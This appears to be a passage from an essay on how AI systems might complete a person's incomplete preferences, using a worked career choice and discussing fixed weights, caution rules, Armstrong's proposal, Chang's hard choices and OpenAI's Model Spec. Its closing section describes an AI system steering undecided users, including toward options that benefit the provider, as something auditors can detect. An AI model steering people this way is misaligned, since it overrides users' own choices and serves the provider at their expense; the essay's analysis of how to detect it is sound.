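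The person in the worked case ranks only seven of the fifteen pairs. There are 33 ways to complete the ranking without ties, and 22 of them put A above B. A is ahead more often only because the table includes A- and no matching version of B, so the count is not a reason to favour A. If we add an option five points worse than B on both values, exactly half of the completions put A above B.

Under expected utility theory, 26 of the 33 rankings also conflict with the person's preferences between gambles, as u1 and u2 represent them. For example, some put D above both A and B. An expected utility maximizer with such a ranking would have to prefer D to a fair toss between A and B, but the person prefers the toss. The other seven rankings come from a fixed weight on family between 0.4 and 0.6.

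### Ties, fixed weights and midpoints

Perhaps the simplest method is to treat every unranked pair as a tie. But B would then tie with both A and A+, even though the person prefers A+ to A. This breaks transitivity, so the designer would have to drop one of the ties or erase that preference.

Calling every gap a tie can still describe how someone chooses. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok 2018) represents a person by two relations. The first contains the rankings the person finds obvious, and it is transitive but may have gaps. The second records choices between pairs, and it is complete but need not be transitive. The choices must respect the obvious rankings and be transitive when combined with them. Filling every gap with a tie meets these conditions. The result does no harm as a list of permissible choices if the system also keeps the original ranking, but it doesn't provide a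 utility function.

A fixed weight completes the ranking. With a weight of w on family, one family point is worth w/(1 − w) points of public service. The person accepts any rate from about 0.67 to 1.5. A weight of 0.55 sets the rate at about 1.22 and ranks A above B, while a weight of 0.45 sets it at about 0.82 and ranks B above A. The designer adds an exact exchange rate between family life and public service, which then applies to every other choice the system makes. A compromise between the two utilities might narrow the range of weights, but it wouldn't select one.

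Developers often fix weights for convenience. Wang notes that engineers set the weights in a self-driving car's planner through test scenarios, and that nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Setting weights this way seems acceptable as long as nobody later reads them as a description of what people value.

At the midpoint of the range, 0.5, a one-point improvement to A would be enough to decide in A's favor, whereas the person needs an improvement of about eight points. The midpoint looks neutral because A and B tie there.

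The midpoint also depends on how the designer describes the range. The person thinks a family point is worth between 0.67 and 1.5 points of public service. The midpoint of those rates is about 1.08, which gives family a weight of 0.52 and ranks A first. Equivalently, a point of public service is worth between 0.67 and 1.5 family points. The midpoint is again about 1.08, but this gives family a weight of 0.48 and ranks B first.

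### Completion by caution

Gilboa and colleagues study a decision maker who must complete an incomplete ranking of uncertain options based on a set of probabilities. Consistency requires the complete ranking to keep every comparison in the incomplete one. Caution requires it to place a sure thing at least as high as an uncertain option, unless the incomplete ranking already places the uncertain option at least as high as the sure thing. They prove that, given standard axioms, both conditions hold exactly when the complete ranking orders options by their lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities.

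They consider Caution a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case. A less cautious decision maker could use only some of the probabilities, or just one, but would then have to decide which. The theorem also covers only gaps in belief, not a gap in values like the one between A and B.

We can still borrow the rule for u1 and u2, where it puts D first and ties A with B. This adds a preference for balance that the person never expressed. It also conflicts with independence. The toss between A and B scores 60 on both utilities, so the person would rank it above D, even though they would rank D above both A and B.

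Gilboa and colleagues think a person can violate independence here without embarrassment. They imagine someone who knows nothing about which of two events will happen, and so ranks a bet on one equal to a bet on the other. That person may still prefer a mixture of the bets to either one, because the mixture removes the uncertainty.

But the violation can leave the person worse off. Suppose they hold D and can exchange it for the toss by giving up one point on both values. The toss minus that point scores 59 on both, so they accept. If the toss gives them A, they hold an option that scores 63 and 55. D minus the point scores 57 on both, so they now rank it higher and swap back, ending up with a worse version of what they started with. They could avoid this by foreseeing the second swap, but the same kind of foresight protects people with gaps in their rankings. Someone who fills gaps to avoid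 money pumps shouldn't fill them with this rule.

The worst-case rule also needs a common scale for u1 and u2, which the person's preferences don't supply. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, solve this problem for gambles over money. For each utility function, they find the sure sum whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility, and then use the lowest of these sums. If someone thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500, its cautious value is $3,500. They prove that an incomplete ranking of such gambles has exactly one completion that follows the rule "when in doubt, go with certainty".

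The completion is unique because everyone in the model measures value in money. For careers, the designer has to choose a yardstick. The designer could ask what score, if it were the same on both values, would make an option as good as A, or could hold public service at 40 and ask what family score would make an option as good as A. For each yardstick, the table gives the lower of the answers from u1 and u2.

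| Yardstick | A | B | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores on both values | 56 | 56 | 58 | D, then A and B tied |
| Family score, with public service at 40 | 80 | 66.7 | 70 | A, D, B |
| Public service score, with family at 40 | 66.7 | 80 | 70 | B, D, A |

A different option comes first under each yardstick, because caution lowers the value of any option the person is unsure how to convert into the yardstick's terms. An option already in those terms needs no conversion, so caution doesn't lower its value.

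Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, apply the method to gains and losses of ordinary goods. Someone who thinks a mug is worth either $1 or $2 will pay at most $1 to buy it but demand at least $2 to sell it. They present this as an explanation of how people behave, and it may be a good one. But if the method were used to complete someone's values, the ranking would depend on what they happen to own.

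### Drawing a weight at random

A designer who doesn't want to choose a weight could have the system draw one at random between 0.4 and 0.6. If the system draws once and keeps the result, the ranking is consistent and preserves every preference the person has. A has an even chance of ranking above B. Drawing separately for each person would also avoid sending everyone with this gap into the same career.

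If the system makes a new draw for each choice, it can reverse its own decisions. Suppose the person holds A+. A draw below 0.4375, which happens about 19% of the time, ranks B above A+. The next draw ranks A above B half the time. Two swaps therefore have about a 9% chance of taking the person from A+ to A, which is worse on every weighting. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, reversals like these make a person with gaps in their ranking look irrational.

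Even with a single draw, the odds depend on which quantity the designer chooses to draw. If the system draws the exchange rate instead of the weight, with every rate from 0.67 to 1.5 points of public service per family point equally likely, A's chance of ranking first rises from 50% to 60%.

*From Preferences to Choice* (Girlanda, 2014) extends Gilboa and colleagues' model to a decision maker who considers several ways of completing the ranking instead of relying on one. The result then depends on the decision maker's attitude to those methods, which the original ranking doesn't determine either.

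### Building one function from partial preferences

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more ambitious method of building a person's utility function from many small preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the inferring, and its designers would supply the right assumptions.

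Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which exist in a person's mental model of the world and compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or being poor. Each has a strength. His procedure groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover every possible situation, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by strength. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the strength of the others.

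He accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants to construct one mainly because utility functions seem less likely to change when an agent modifies itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather design a stable result than let unstable preferences drift until they settle.

In the worked case, it is easy to find the partial preferences: the person prefers more family life with public service held constant, and more public service with family life held constant. The difficulty is finding a common scale. One mechanical solution is to divide each score by the range it covers and give the results equal weight. Among the six options, family scores run from 40 to 85 and public service scores from 35 to 85, so this method gives family an effective weight of about 0.53 and ranks A above B. But only A- has a public service score below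 40. Without A-, the two ranges are the same and A ties with B, so ranking A above B depends on including an option that nobody would choose.

Armstrong also suggests setting the scale from partial preferences that involve trade-offs. This is better because it uses the person's own judgments, but those judgments gave us a range from 0.4 to 0.6 in the first place.

He acknowledges that designers could carry out the procedure in many ways, and hopes the differences won't matter much as long as every version avoids disasters. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applies the procedure to a simple agent and finds that there may be a cleaner way to combine the partial preferences. His hope seems reasonable for avoiding disasters, because any weight in the person's range will stop a system from choosing A- when A is available. But A and B are very different lives, and a design detail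 that doesn't affect safety could decide which one the person gets.

### The philosophical case for a complete ranking

The most persuasive argument for completion may be one that accepts incommensurability. Andreou's *Incommensurable alternatives and rational choice* (2005) argues that people can have complete preferences over the incommensurable options they face, and that thinking about incommensurability suggests they should.

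The compatibility claim is plausible, since a person can prefer one of two incommensurable careers without making a mistake. They might also want to have a preference, because they can't pursue both careers fully, and if they never settle on one they may spend years switching between them and make little progress in either.

This gives the person a reason to form a preference, perhaps by committing to one career, but it isn't evidence that they already have one. A weight of 0.45 would meet the need as well as a weight of 0.55. The claim also covers only options the person faces. A utility function ranks every pair of options, including a vast number that will never come up, so the argument supports much less completion than a designer would need to build such a function.

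Anderson (2016) defends a related thesis, that people are able to prefer one option or be indifferent, whatever the options are. Even if that is true, being able to form a preference is different from having one, and a system that ranks A above B on a person's behalf isn't reporting a preference they have formed.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, make the bolder claim that there are no gaps in value to fill. They argue that if we can assess two things for goodness at all, one must be at least as good as the other. They think the same holds for every ordinary comparative, such as "funnier" or "healthier".

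Dorr and colleagues' main evidence comes from inferences that people make without hesitation. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's paper is better. If Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is at least as good. If the two papers were incomparable, the premises would be true and the conclusions false. The inferences seem just as good with "admire" or "dance beautifully", and even with made-up words, so Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that comparatives never allow incomparability.

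Dorr and colleagues discuss some comparatives that seem to leave pairs unranked. Logicians call one proposition "at least as strong as" another when it entails the other, and for many pairs neither proposition entails the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is a stipulated technical use, which doesn't get its meaning from "strong" in the ordinary way. Similarly, if Hilary is more interested in mathematics than Logan but less interested in physics, neither is "at least as interested in every subject" as the other. They reply that this phrase makes a separate comparison for each subject, so it isn't a single comparative.

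That reply suggests a way to resist the argument. Someone who says neither career is better may also be making several comparisons, one for each thing that matters, and may doubt that there is an overall comparison as well. Dorr and colleagues would answer that "better" behaves like an ordinary adjective and "interested in every subject" doesn't. Their point about grammar is fair, but it's less clear that we can learn from grammar how much family life matters compared with public service.

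In an example from the linguist Hans Kamp, Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems, and we have no rule for weighing the two abilities. If one of them must be at least as clever as the other, something ought to explain which. Dorr and colleagues can allow that "clever" is vague, because they think a statement of the form "either P or not P" is true even when P is vague. Smith would then be cleverer than Jones, less clever, or equally clever, but there might be no definite answer as to which.

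In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume comparability and derive further controversial conclusions from it. They acknowledge that readers who reject those conclusions may treat the derivations as new arguments against comparability.

Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about comparability, a designer couldn't work out from that which weight to use, and a person's preferences could still have gaps.

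The claim that everything is comparable doesn't always imply a complete ranking. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that no two things of value are incomparable, but uses a broader notion of comparability, on which two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Dorr and colleagues therefore count Chang among their opponents.

### Practical reasons to complete

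A complete rule treats like cases alike and avoids delay. Wang describes a proposed policy for donated livers that ranks patients across the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Whenever a liver becomes available, the policy produces a single list, so nobody has to argue about fairness and transport time while the organ deteriorates. Speed matters even more in driving, where a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous.

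These are good reasons to have a complete rule for a particular job, but they don't require anyone to believe that the rule describes what people value. The officials who set the distance penalty can record that other penalties were equally acceptable, and revise the policy later without having to call the first version a mistake.

Planning is also easier with one number. A planner that maximizes a single utility function only has to store the best plan it has found so far. If it compares plans on both u1 and u2, it has to store every plan that no other plan beats on both, and there may be thousands.

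The planner needs a single weight for each search, but it can search more than once. It can find the best plan with a weight of 0.42, then the best with a weight of 0.58, and show the person both plans, each of which is maximal. Two searches take more computing time than one, but usually much less than keeping all the maximal plans.

The strongest practical case for completing a ranking seems to come from comparison across people, since a system that serves many people has to weigh their interests against each other. In *combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong describes the obvious method of weighting each person's utility function by some measure of intensity, adding the functions together and maximizing the total. He notes some arguments against it, including that many people have preferences about how others live. The method also appears to require a complete ranking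 from everyone first.

A joint decision doesn't always need each person's ranking to be complete. Suppose the person in the worked case has to move with a partner, whose complete preferences favour A over B by ten points. Adding those ten points to the person's score for A puts A ahead by 18 points using u1 and by 2 points using u2, so the couple's total favours A even though the person's ranking is still incomplete. If the partner favoured A by only five points, A would be ahead by 13 using u1 but behind by 3 using u2, so the couple's ranking would be incomplete too.

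Both calculations assume that a point for one partner is worth the same as a point for the other. Justifying that assumption is probably the hardest problem in comparing people's interests, and completing each person's ranking doesn't help solve it.

### A checklist for completions

Before a system uses a completion, its designers can check three things.

1. What does the completion add? The designers should list the new verdicts and show the important ones to the person. In the worked case, a weight of 0.55 adds eight. Seven are preferences, such as A over B and B+ over A, and the last is an exact tie between B and D. The designers should also look for general attitudes that the method brings in, such as the worst-case rule's liking for balance. If the person rejects any of these, the method is a poor fit for their values.

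2. How far does the result depend on an arbitrary choice? The designers can repeat the calculation with other weights, scales, yardsticks and lists of options that fit the person's preferences equally well. A+ ranks above A every time. The order of A and B changes if the weight falls from 0.55 to 0.45, or if the family scale replaces the public service scale in the cautious method. A verdict that changes in this way comes from the designers' choices, not from the person.

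3. Can anyone undo it? With a fixed weight, nobody can recover the original gaps from the completed ranking, so the system has to store the incomplete ranking separately, as Nishimura and Ok's model does. The worst-case rule is unusual in this respect, because one can recover the original preferences by keeping only the verdicts that survive every mixture with a third option. For example, the rule ranks D above A, but if we mix each of them equally with B, the mixture containing A wins by 60 to 57. So the preference for D over A must have come from the rule. Recovering the ranking doesn't reverse what the system has already done with it, though. Someone who has spent ten years in one career can't get those years back, so designers should demand more from a completion when the choices it controls are hard to reverse.

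## Who should settle a choice that the person's values leave open

Keeping a gap in the record doesn't remove the need to act. In the worked case, the offers of A and B may expire before the person has thought the choice through. When a system helps with a choice like this, it matters who makes it and what the system infers from it afterwards.

### Picking an option and recording a preference

Suppose the system tosses a coin between A and B, and the person gets A. The result is no evidence about what the person values, because those values did not affect the toss. But suppose another part of the system treats the logged result as the person's preference and infers that the person gives family a weight above 0.5. The range of acceptable weights then narrows from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6. This adds four preferences the person never had: A over B, A over D, A+ over B, and A+ over B+.

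If the next toss settles a pair that would tie at the midpoint of the new range, the range halves again. After five tosses in all, the range is about 0.006 wide. The system then has an almost exact exchange rate between family life and public service that comes entirely from coin tosses.

A system turns a pick into a preference when it uses that pick to settle a different choice. Training a model on past choices does this unless the logs mark which choices were picks. Offering the last pick as the default next time has a milder effect of the same kind.

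The system has to remember its picks, because the rules that protect an agent from money pumps depend on what it has turned down. It can keep them in a separate history, with entries such as "took A by coin toss in March". It would check this history before trading A for B and then B for A-, but not when comparing two new jobs.

Picks that the person makes are harder to classify, because choosing can change what someone prefers. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) cites evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and a study in which infants' choices changed their later preferences much as adults' choices do. If the person picks A by coin toss and truly prefers it a year later, the system should record the new preference and note that it came after the pick. They might equally have come to prefer B after a year in it,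 so the preference doesn't show that A was the better career.

### Commitment, drifting and coin tosses

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that whether someone may toss a coin between unranked options depends on why they are unranked. A toss is fine if the person is uncertain how the options compare, because the choice is then like one between two black boxes. It is also fine if the options are incomparable, because they then fall outside the scope of rational choice, or if "better" is vague, because the person may make the word precise in either direction. But Chang holds that two options being on a par never makes a toss permissible, and calls only these cases hard choices.

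Chang thinks a person facing options on a par can create a new reason to choose one of them, which a coin can't do. Goodman explains that given reasons rest on facts outside the person, such as how many patients a clinic treats. When the given reasons are on a par, the person can commit to one option by putting their will behind a feature of it, and this commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports an example from a talk Chang gave in 2025, in which Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par and you make Harry the best person to spend your life with by committing to him. If you instead drift into a life with Harry, choosing him intentionally but without committing to him, he remains on a par with the other two.

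A system that records a commitment must also record how far it extends. Suppose the person commits to looking after their parents and takes A. The system could raise the lowest acceptable weight on family to 0.52, so that A beats B by at least 1.6 points. But that would also affect every other choice between family and public service, including the choice between A and D. Or it could leave the weights alone and record a reason that applies only to these parents and these ten years. The narrower record fits Chang's example better, since committing to Harry is no reason to prefer other people who resemble him.

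The claim that people can create reasons is controversial. In *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang contrasts it with the common view that rational agents only discover reasons, and she doesn't expect a brief discussion to convince anyone. However, much of the practical advice doesn't depend on this claim, because the advice also follows if several rankings are permissible, as Hájek and Rabinowicz think.

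The restriction on coins is harder to defend. Wang thinks a coin toss is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper, but not for Sartre's student, who is torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. According to Wang, Chang would find something wrong with the toss even for the holiday. But Chang also allows that people can drift into an option, and it isn't obvious why tossing a coin is worse than drifting, since neither gives the person a reason for what they get.

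A system often can't tell whether A and B are on a par, incomparable or a vague case, so it can't know whether Chang's restriction applies. Boot argued that the difference between parity and incomparability has no practical importance. If Chang is right about coin flips, the difference does matter in practice, but only for someone who can tell the two apart.

The restriction covers only permission that comes from how the options compare. Chang distinguishes this from outside considerations, such as which method would save the most time. A car with half a second to choose between two paths may therefore have a good reason to pick at random, even if the paths are on a par.

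### Machines that return hard choices

Chang concludes that a machine that chooses for people should recognize hard choices and, in a phrase Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input". As Cheng reports the argument, it isn't enough for the machine to predict how someone would commit, because their values will diverge from the machine's if they never actually make the commitment. Suppose a system is 90% sure the person would commit to family, and enrols them in A. Even if the forecast is right, the person hasn't made the commitment that, on Chang's view, would have made A the better career.

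In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that such a system would handle easy choices well and go wrong only in hard ones. Chang compares the system to well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. None of these choices need be bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. This is perhaps Chang's best argument for returning choices to the person, because it applies wherever more than one option is reasonable, whether or not parity exists.

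Chang is leading a project to build systems of this kind. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project using simplified models, with a grant from UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder. The roboticist Nick Hawes is co-lead, and the team includes engineers and the logician Kit Fine. The project aims to develop tools that identify hard choices, and to develop models that let people clarify their values, commit to them and change them over time.

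In recruitment, for example, the system would compare candidates on criteria that people have programmed and flag hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would then say which values matter most in that case, and its answer would affect the appointment and how the algorithm works in future. The team is also making a prototype app that uses language models to help individuals. A user describes a choice, and the app works out whether it is hard, goes through the values involved and asks the user for commitments that could resolve it.

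Letting the committee's answer shape the algorithm makes sense if the committee has committed to a value. But if its members were tired and just took the candidate at the top of the page, the algorithm would treat that choice as a preference and use it to rank later applicants. A committee should probably be able to fill one post without changing how the system ranks the next set of candidates.

### Goodman's stronger claim

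Goodman argues that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices. One reason Goodman gives is that machine learning requires an objective function, which scores each result with one number, and one number can't represent options that are on a par. Goodman adds that what a person values may not be settled until they choose, so a system can't always learn it by watching them beforehand.

This shows a limit on single objective functions, but a system can use several objective functions to represent a gap in a person's preferences, as Wang's ensemble does. It can also break any deadlock by flipping a coin. So the claim that AI cannot resolve hard choices depends on Chang's view that resolving one requires a commitment and that only a person can make it.

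Goodman's main example for the second half is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such algorithms, and some of them conflict. Suppose 60% of the women who apply would do the job well and 30% of the men would, and the algorithm scores each applicant by the success rate for their sex. The scores are accurate for each group, but a woman who would do the job well scores 0.6 and an equally good man scores 0.3. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that conditions like accuracy for each group and equal scores for equally good applicants are generally incompatible, even approximately.

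Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The proof doesn't show this, because two definitions can conflict even when one is clearly better for a particular job. But when well-informed people can't rank the definitions, somebody should choose one openly. Goodman suspects that research on fair algorithms has had little effect because organizations are reluctant to commit to a definition. An organization that accepts its software's default settings has drifted into a definition without committing to it.

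The commitments people make when they design the system may not be enough. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree that robots can't create reasons by an act of will, but doubt that designers or users can always supply them for an autonomous robot. For example, a designer's commitment to careful driving may not settle a choice that nobody foresaw.

### Wang's objections and the resolution problem

Wang agrees that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, but thinks Chang and Goodman argue for this badly. Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI the argument covers, and Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. An advanced language model can probably label a difficult choice as hard if someone describes it, and explain which option does better on which value. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model isn't weighing objectives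 of its own.

Wang also denies that a machine must recognize hard choices just because people face them. People have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them without requiring the programs to recognize hard choices. But Wang concedes that AI systems are often more general than those programs and work with less supervision. The comparison is therefore least reassuring for an assistant that makes many kinds of decisions for the same person.

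Another objection is that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons an agent has, and Wang thinks no current AI responds to reasons. A driving algorithm might always choose arriving late over taking a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. That is the right ranking, but on Wang's view the algorithm doesn't choose it for a reason. Chang could reply that a machine can return a choice to the person without responding to reasons itself, because it only has to detect that the person's reasons don't settle the choice.

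Even a machine that could do so would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice when it goes from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning anything new. People do this by reconsidering their aims. If Sartre's student had thought it through and joined the fight, he would have remade himself, which he wouldn't have done by tossing a coin. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang doesn't claim that this could never change.

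The problem may matter less than it seems for a system acting on someone else's behalf. If an AI revised its objectives until it preferred A, it would resolve its own hard choice, but the person would still be undecided. The AI would have filled the gap in the person's ranking with its own preference.

### Return the choice, pick at random, or let the AI decide

Wang compares three responses for an AI agent that has identified a hard choice. The table adds some considerations that Wang doesn't discuss.

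| | Return it to a person | Pick at random | Let the AI revise its objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow | Immediate | Unknown |
| Stakes | Suits rare, serious choices | Suits small or reversible choices | Hard to justify when stakes are high |
| Who is accountable | The person, if they had time and information | Whoever approved the use of chance | Unclear |
| Main risk | Delay or careless approval | Treating a serious choice lightly | Objectives that drift from people's values and are harder to trace |

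Wang thinks the case for the third response begins where neither of the others is suitable. The third response might also matter for accountability. A random pick breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and what it does, so if society ever wants to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, the agent itself must have resolved it. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem sceptical that AI agents can be accountable. Accountability is less difficult for the people involved, because officials who approve a lottery are as answerable for it as they would be for a fixed rule.

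A self-driving car can't keep handing choices back to a passenger, but it can often pick at random instead of using the third response. Suppose it can pass a fallen branch on either side, and neither path is better. It can pick either one, provided it keeps to that pick. The car's planner selects a path at every time step, and if it made a new random pick each time, the car might swerve back and forth and hit the branch.

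More serious choices, such as how much risk to impose on cyclists to save passengers time, come up on almost every journey. People can still settle these by choosing between policies before the car leaves the factory.

The liver policy that Wang describes works the same way, since officials can choose its distance penalty before any liver arrives. Suppose one patient scores 30 for urgency and is 400 miles from the donor liver, and another scores 25 and is 100 miles away. If the policy subtracts 0.01 points per mile, the first patient leads 26 to 24. If it subtracts 0.02, the second leads 23 to 22. If officials think both penalties are equally acceptable, they could instead hold a lottery between any patients whose order depends on the penalty. Wang notes that random selection is fast and cheap, and may be fairer.

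Returning a choice to the person can also fail. Crootof and Kaminski (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn that policymakers often try to fix an algorithm's shortcomings by inserting a human, without considering how the human and the machine will work together. The person in the worked case can't rank eight of the fifteen pairs of options. If a system asked about every such pair, they might start approving whatever came first, which Chang would call drifting. A system should therefore return only the choices that arise and that matter to the person. Wang similarly suggests concentrating on choices that an agent doesn't have to make often or quickly.

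### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. An AI tutor, for example, would follow standards for good tutoring. AI systems would then not need to rank every option for every user.

Wang replies that the norms for a role can also leave options unranked. A hospital's norms might require both efficiency and fairness but include no rule for how much of one to give up for the other. Wang adds that developers will probably keep using preferences, partly because data on people's behaviour are abundant and partly because the alternatives rely more on experts and so are less democratic.

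Role norms can settle who should choose when a person's values leave a gap, though Wang is right that they don't remove the gap. The norm that a careers adviser shouldn't choose a client's career applies even though it doesn't rank law against the clarinet. A driver on a motorway should choose the lane rather than stop to ask which one a passenger prefers. Norms about who decides can also conflict, for instance when an adviser should leave the decision to the client but should also stop them from missing a deadline. Even so, people may find it easier to agree on who decides than on how much family life counts against public service.

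### What developers tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency, which includes helping people make their own choices, as one of the Spec's five values.

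The passage most relevant to choices that a person's values leave open is in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026). It allows a model to consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and to raise those points with the user. But the model shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision the user has made. This is close to Chang's point about predicting commitments. The passage implies that a model that is 90% sure the person would choose A should still leave the choice to them.

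The passage's examples are easier than the choice between A and B. One user might regret sending an angry email, and another might realize that a harder path serves their deeper commitments. Reflection would give both an answer, but someone with a lasting gap might reflect for years without finding one. The passage also doesn't explain what to do if such a person can't answer before a deadline. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model to handle difficult cases.

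The Spec also has new guidance on memories and past conversations, which Mowshowitz summarizes as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it. This sensibly guards against mistaking an arbitrary pick for a preference. If the person once took a job near their parents because a coin landed heads, a model that remembers the job shouldn't conclude that they put family first. But OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

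Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. An emphasis on character doesn't by itself determine who should make a choice that a person's values leave open. One kind friend might choose for someone exhausted by a decision, while another might insist on leaving it to them.

### A procedure for A and B

Suppose the person has offers for both careers, and a system is managing the replies. It has checked the facts, dropped any option that is worse than another, and confirmed that the person still can't rank A and B. Its next step depends on whether the person can answer.

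| Situation | What the system does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| The person can answer | Presents both options and leaves the choice to them | The choice, and any commitment in the person's own words |
| Nobody can reach the person | Delays if it can, then follows earlier instructions, then makes the pick that is easiest to undo | A pick by the system, with no change to the weights |
| The person can't decide in time | Uses a fallback that the person chose beforehand | The fallback, with no change to the weights |

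If the person can answer, the system should explain that A is 40 points better for family, that B is 40 points better for public service, and that their own values don't put either first. It can ask whether any fact would help them decide. It should let them toss a coin if they want to, and if the result disappoints them, they may have had a preference after all. If they choose A, the system should keep the range of weights at 0.4 to 0.6 unless they say their view of family has changed more generally.

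When nobody can reach the person, the system can keep both offers open until they can choose. Suppose waiting lowers the result by two points on both values, whichever career they eventually take. A coin weighted to match their probability of choosing A would give the same chances of each career without that loss. So the coin scores better, unless the person might learn something or form a preference in the meantime. The remaining reason to wait is that they may care about making the choice themselves, which the scores don't measure. The system should ask about this in advance, because some people would give up far more than two points to make the choice and others would be glad to avoid it.

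If the system has to act and has no instructions, it should check whether one option would be easier for the person to reverse. If B has a three-month trial period and A requires selling a house, B is the better pick for now, even though it isn't the better career. If both are equally hard to undo, flipping a coin is fairer than a fixed rule that sends everyone with this gap into the same career. If the person has said they would hate to have a coin decide, the system could choose D if it is available, since the person prefers neither A nor B to it.

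A person who can't decide in time can still decide how the choice should be made. A week before the offers expire, the system can ask what should happen if they are still undecided. They might name a friend to choose, accept a coin toss or ask for whichever option is easier to leave. If they don't answer, the system has to treat them like someone it can't reach. It shouldn't treat their silence as choosing the option at the top of the list.

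### Signs of steering

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, says that models should by default avoid steering users with an agenda. A system can also steer people without one, for example because its training data contain more stories about happy families than about happy civil servants. Someone with a gap is especially easy to steer, because a slight push can decide the matter and they won't feel that they acted against their values. No single choice will look wrong, as in Chang's example of the parents, so an auditor has to look at patterns:

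- The person's choice depends on presentation. If they take A when the system describes it first and B when it describes B first, the order is deciding for them.
- People's choices depend on which version of the system they use. Suppose a developer assigns 200 people with this gap to two versions at random, and 70 of 100 choose A with one version but only 50 of 100 with the other. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It doesn't show which version is steering, because nothing guarantees that an even split is the neutral result.
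- The range of weights narrows although the person hasn't mentioned a new fact, reason or commitment. The system may be learning from its own picks.
- The system returns fewer choices over time, while the person, when asked directly, still can't rank the same kinds of options.
- The unranked choices tend to go the way that benefits the provider, such as towards the career that needs a more expensive subscription.

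The developer can run most of these checks without knowing which career is better. The person can run a simpler check by asking the system to make the best case for the option they are about to turn down. If the two options' scores are as evenly balanced as A's and B's, but that case is much weaker than the one the system made for the other option, the person has a reason to get advice from someone else before choosing.
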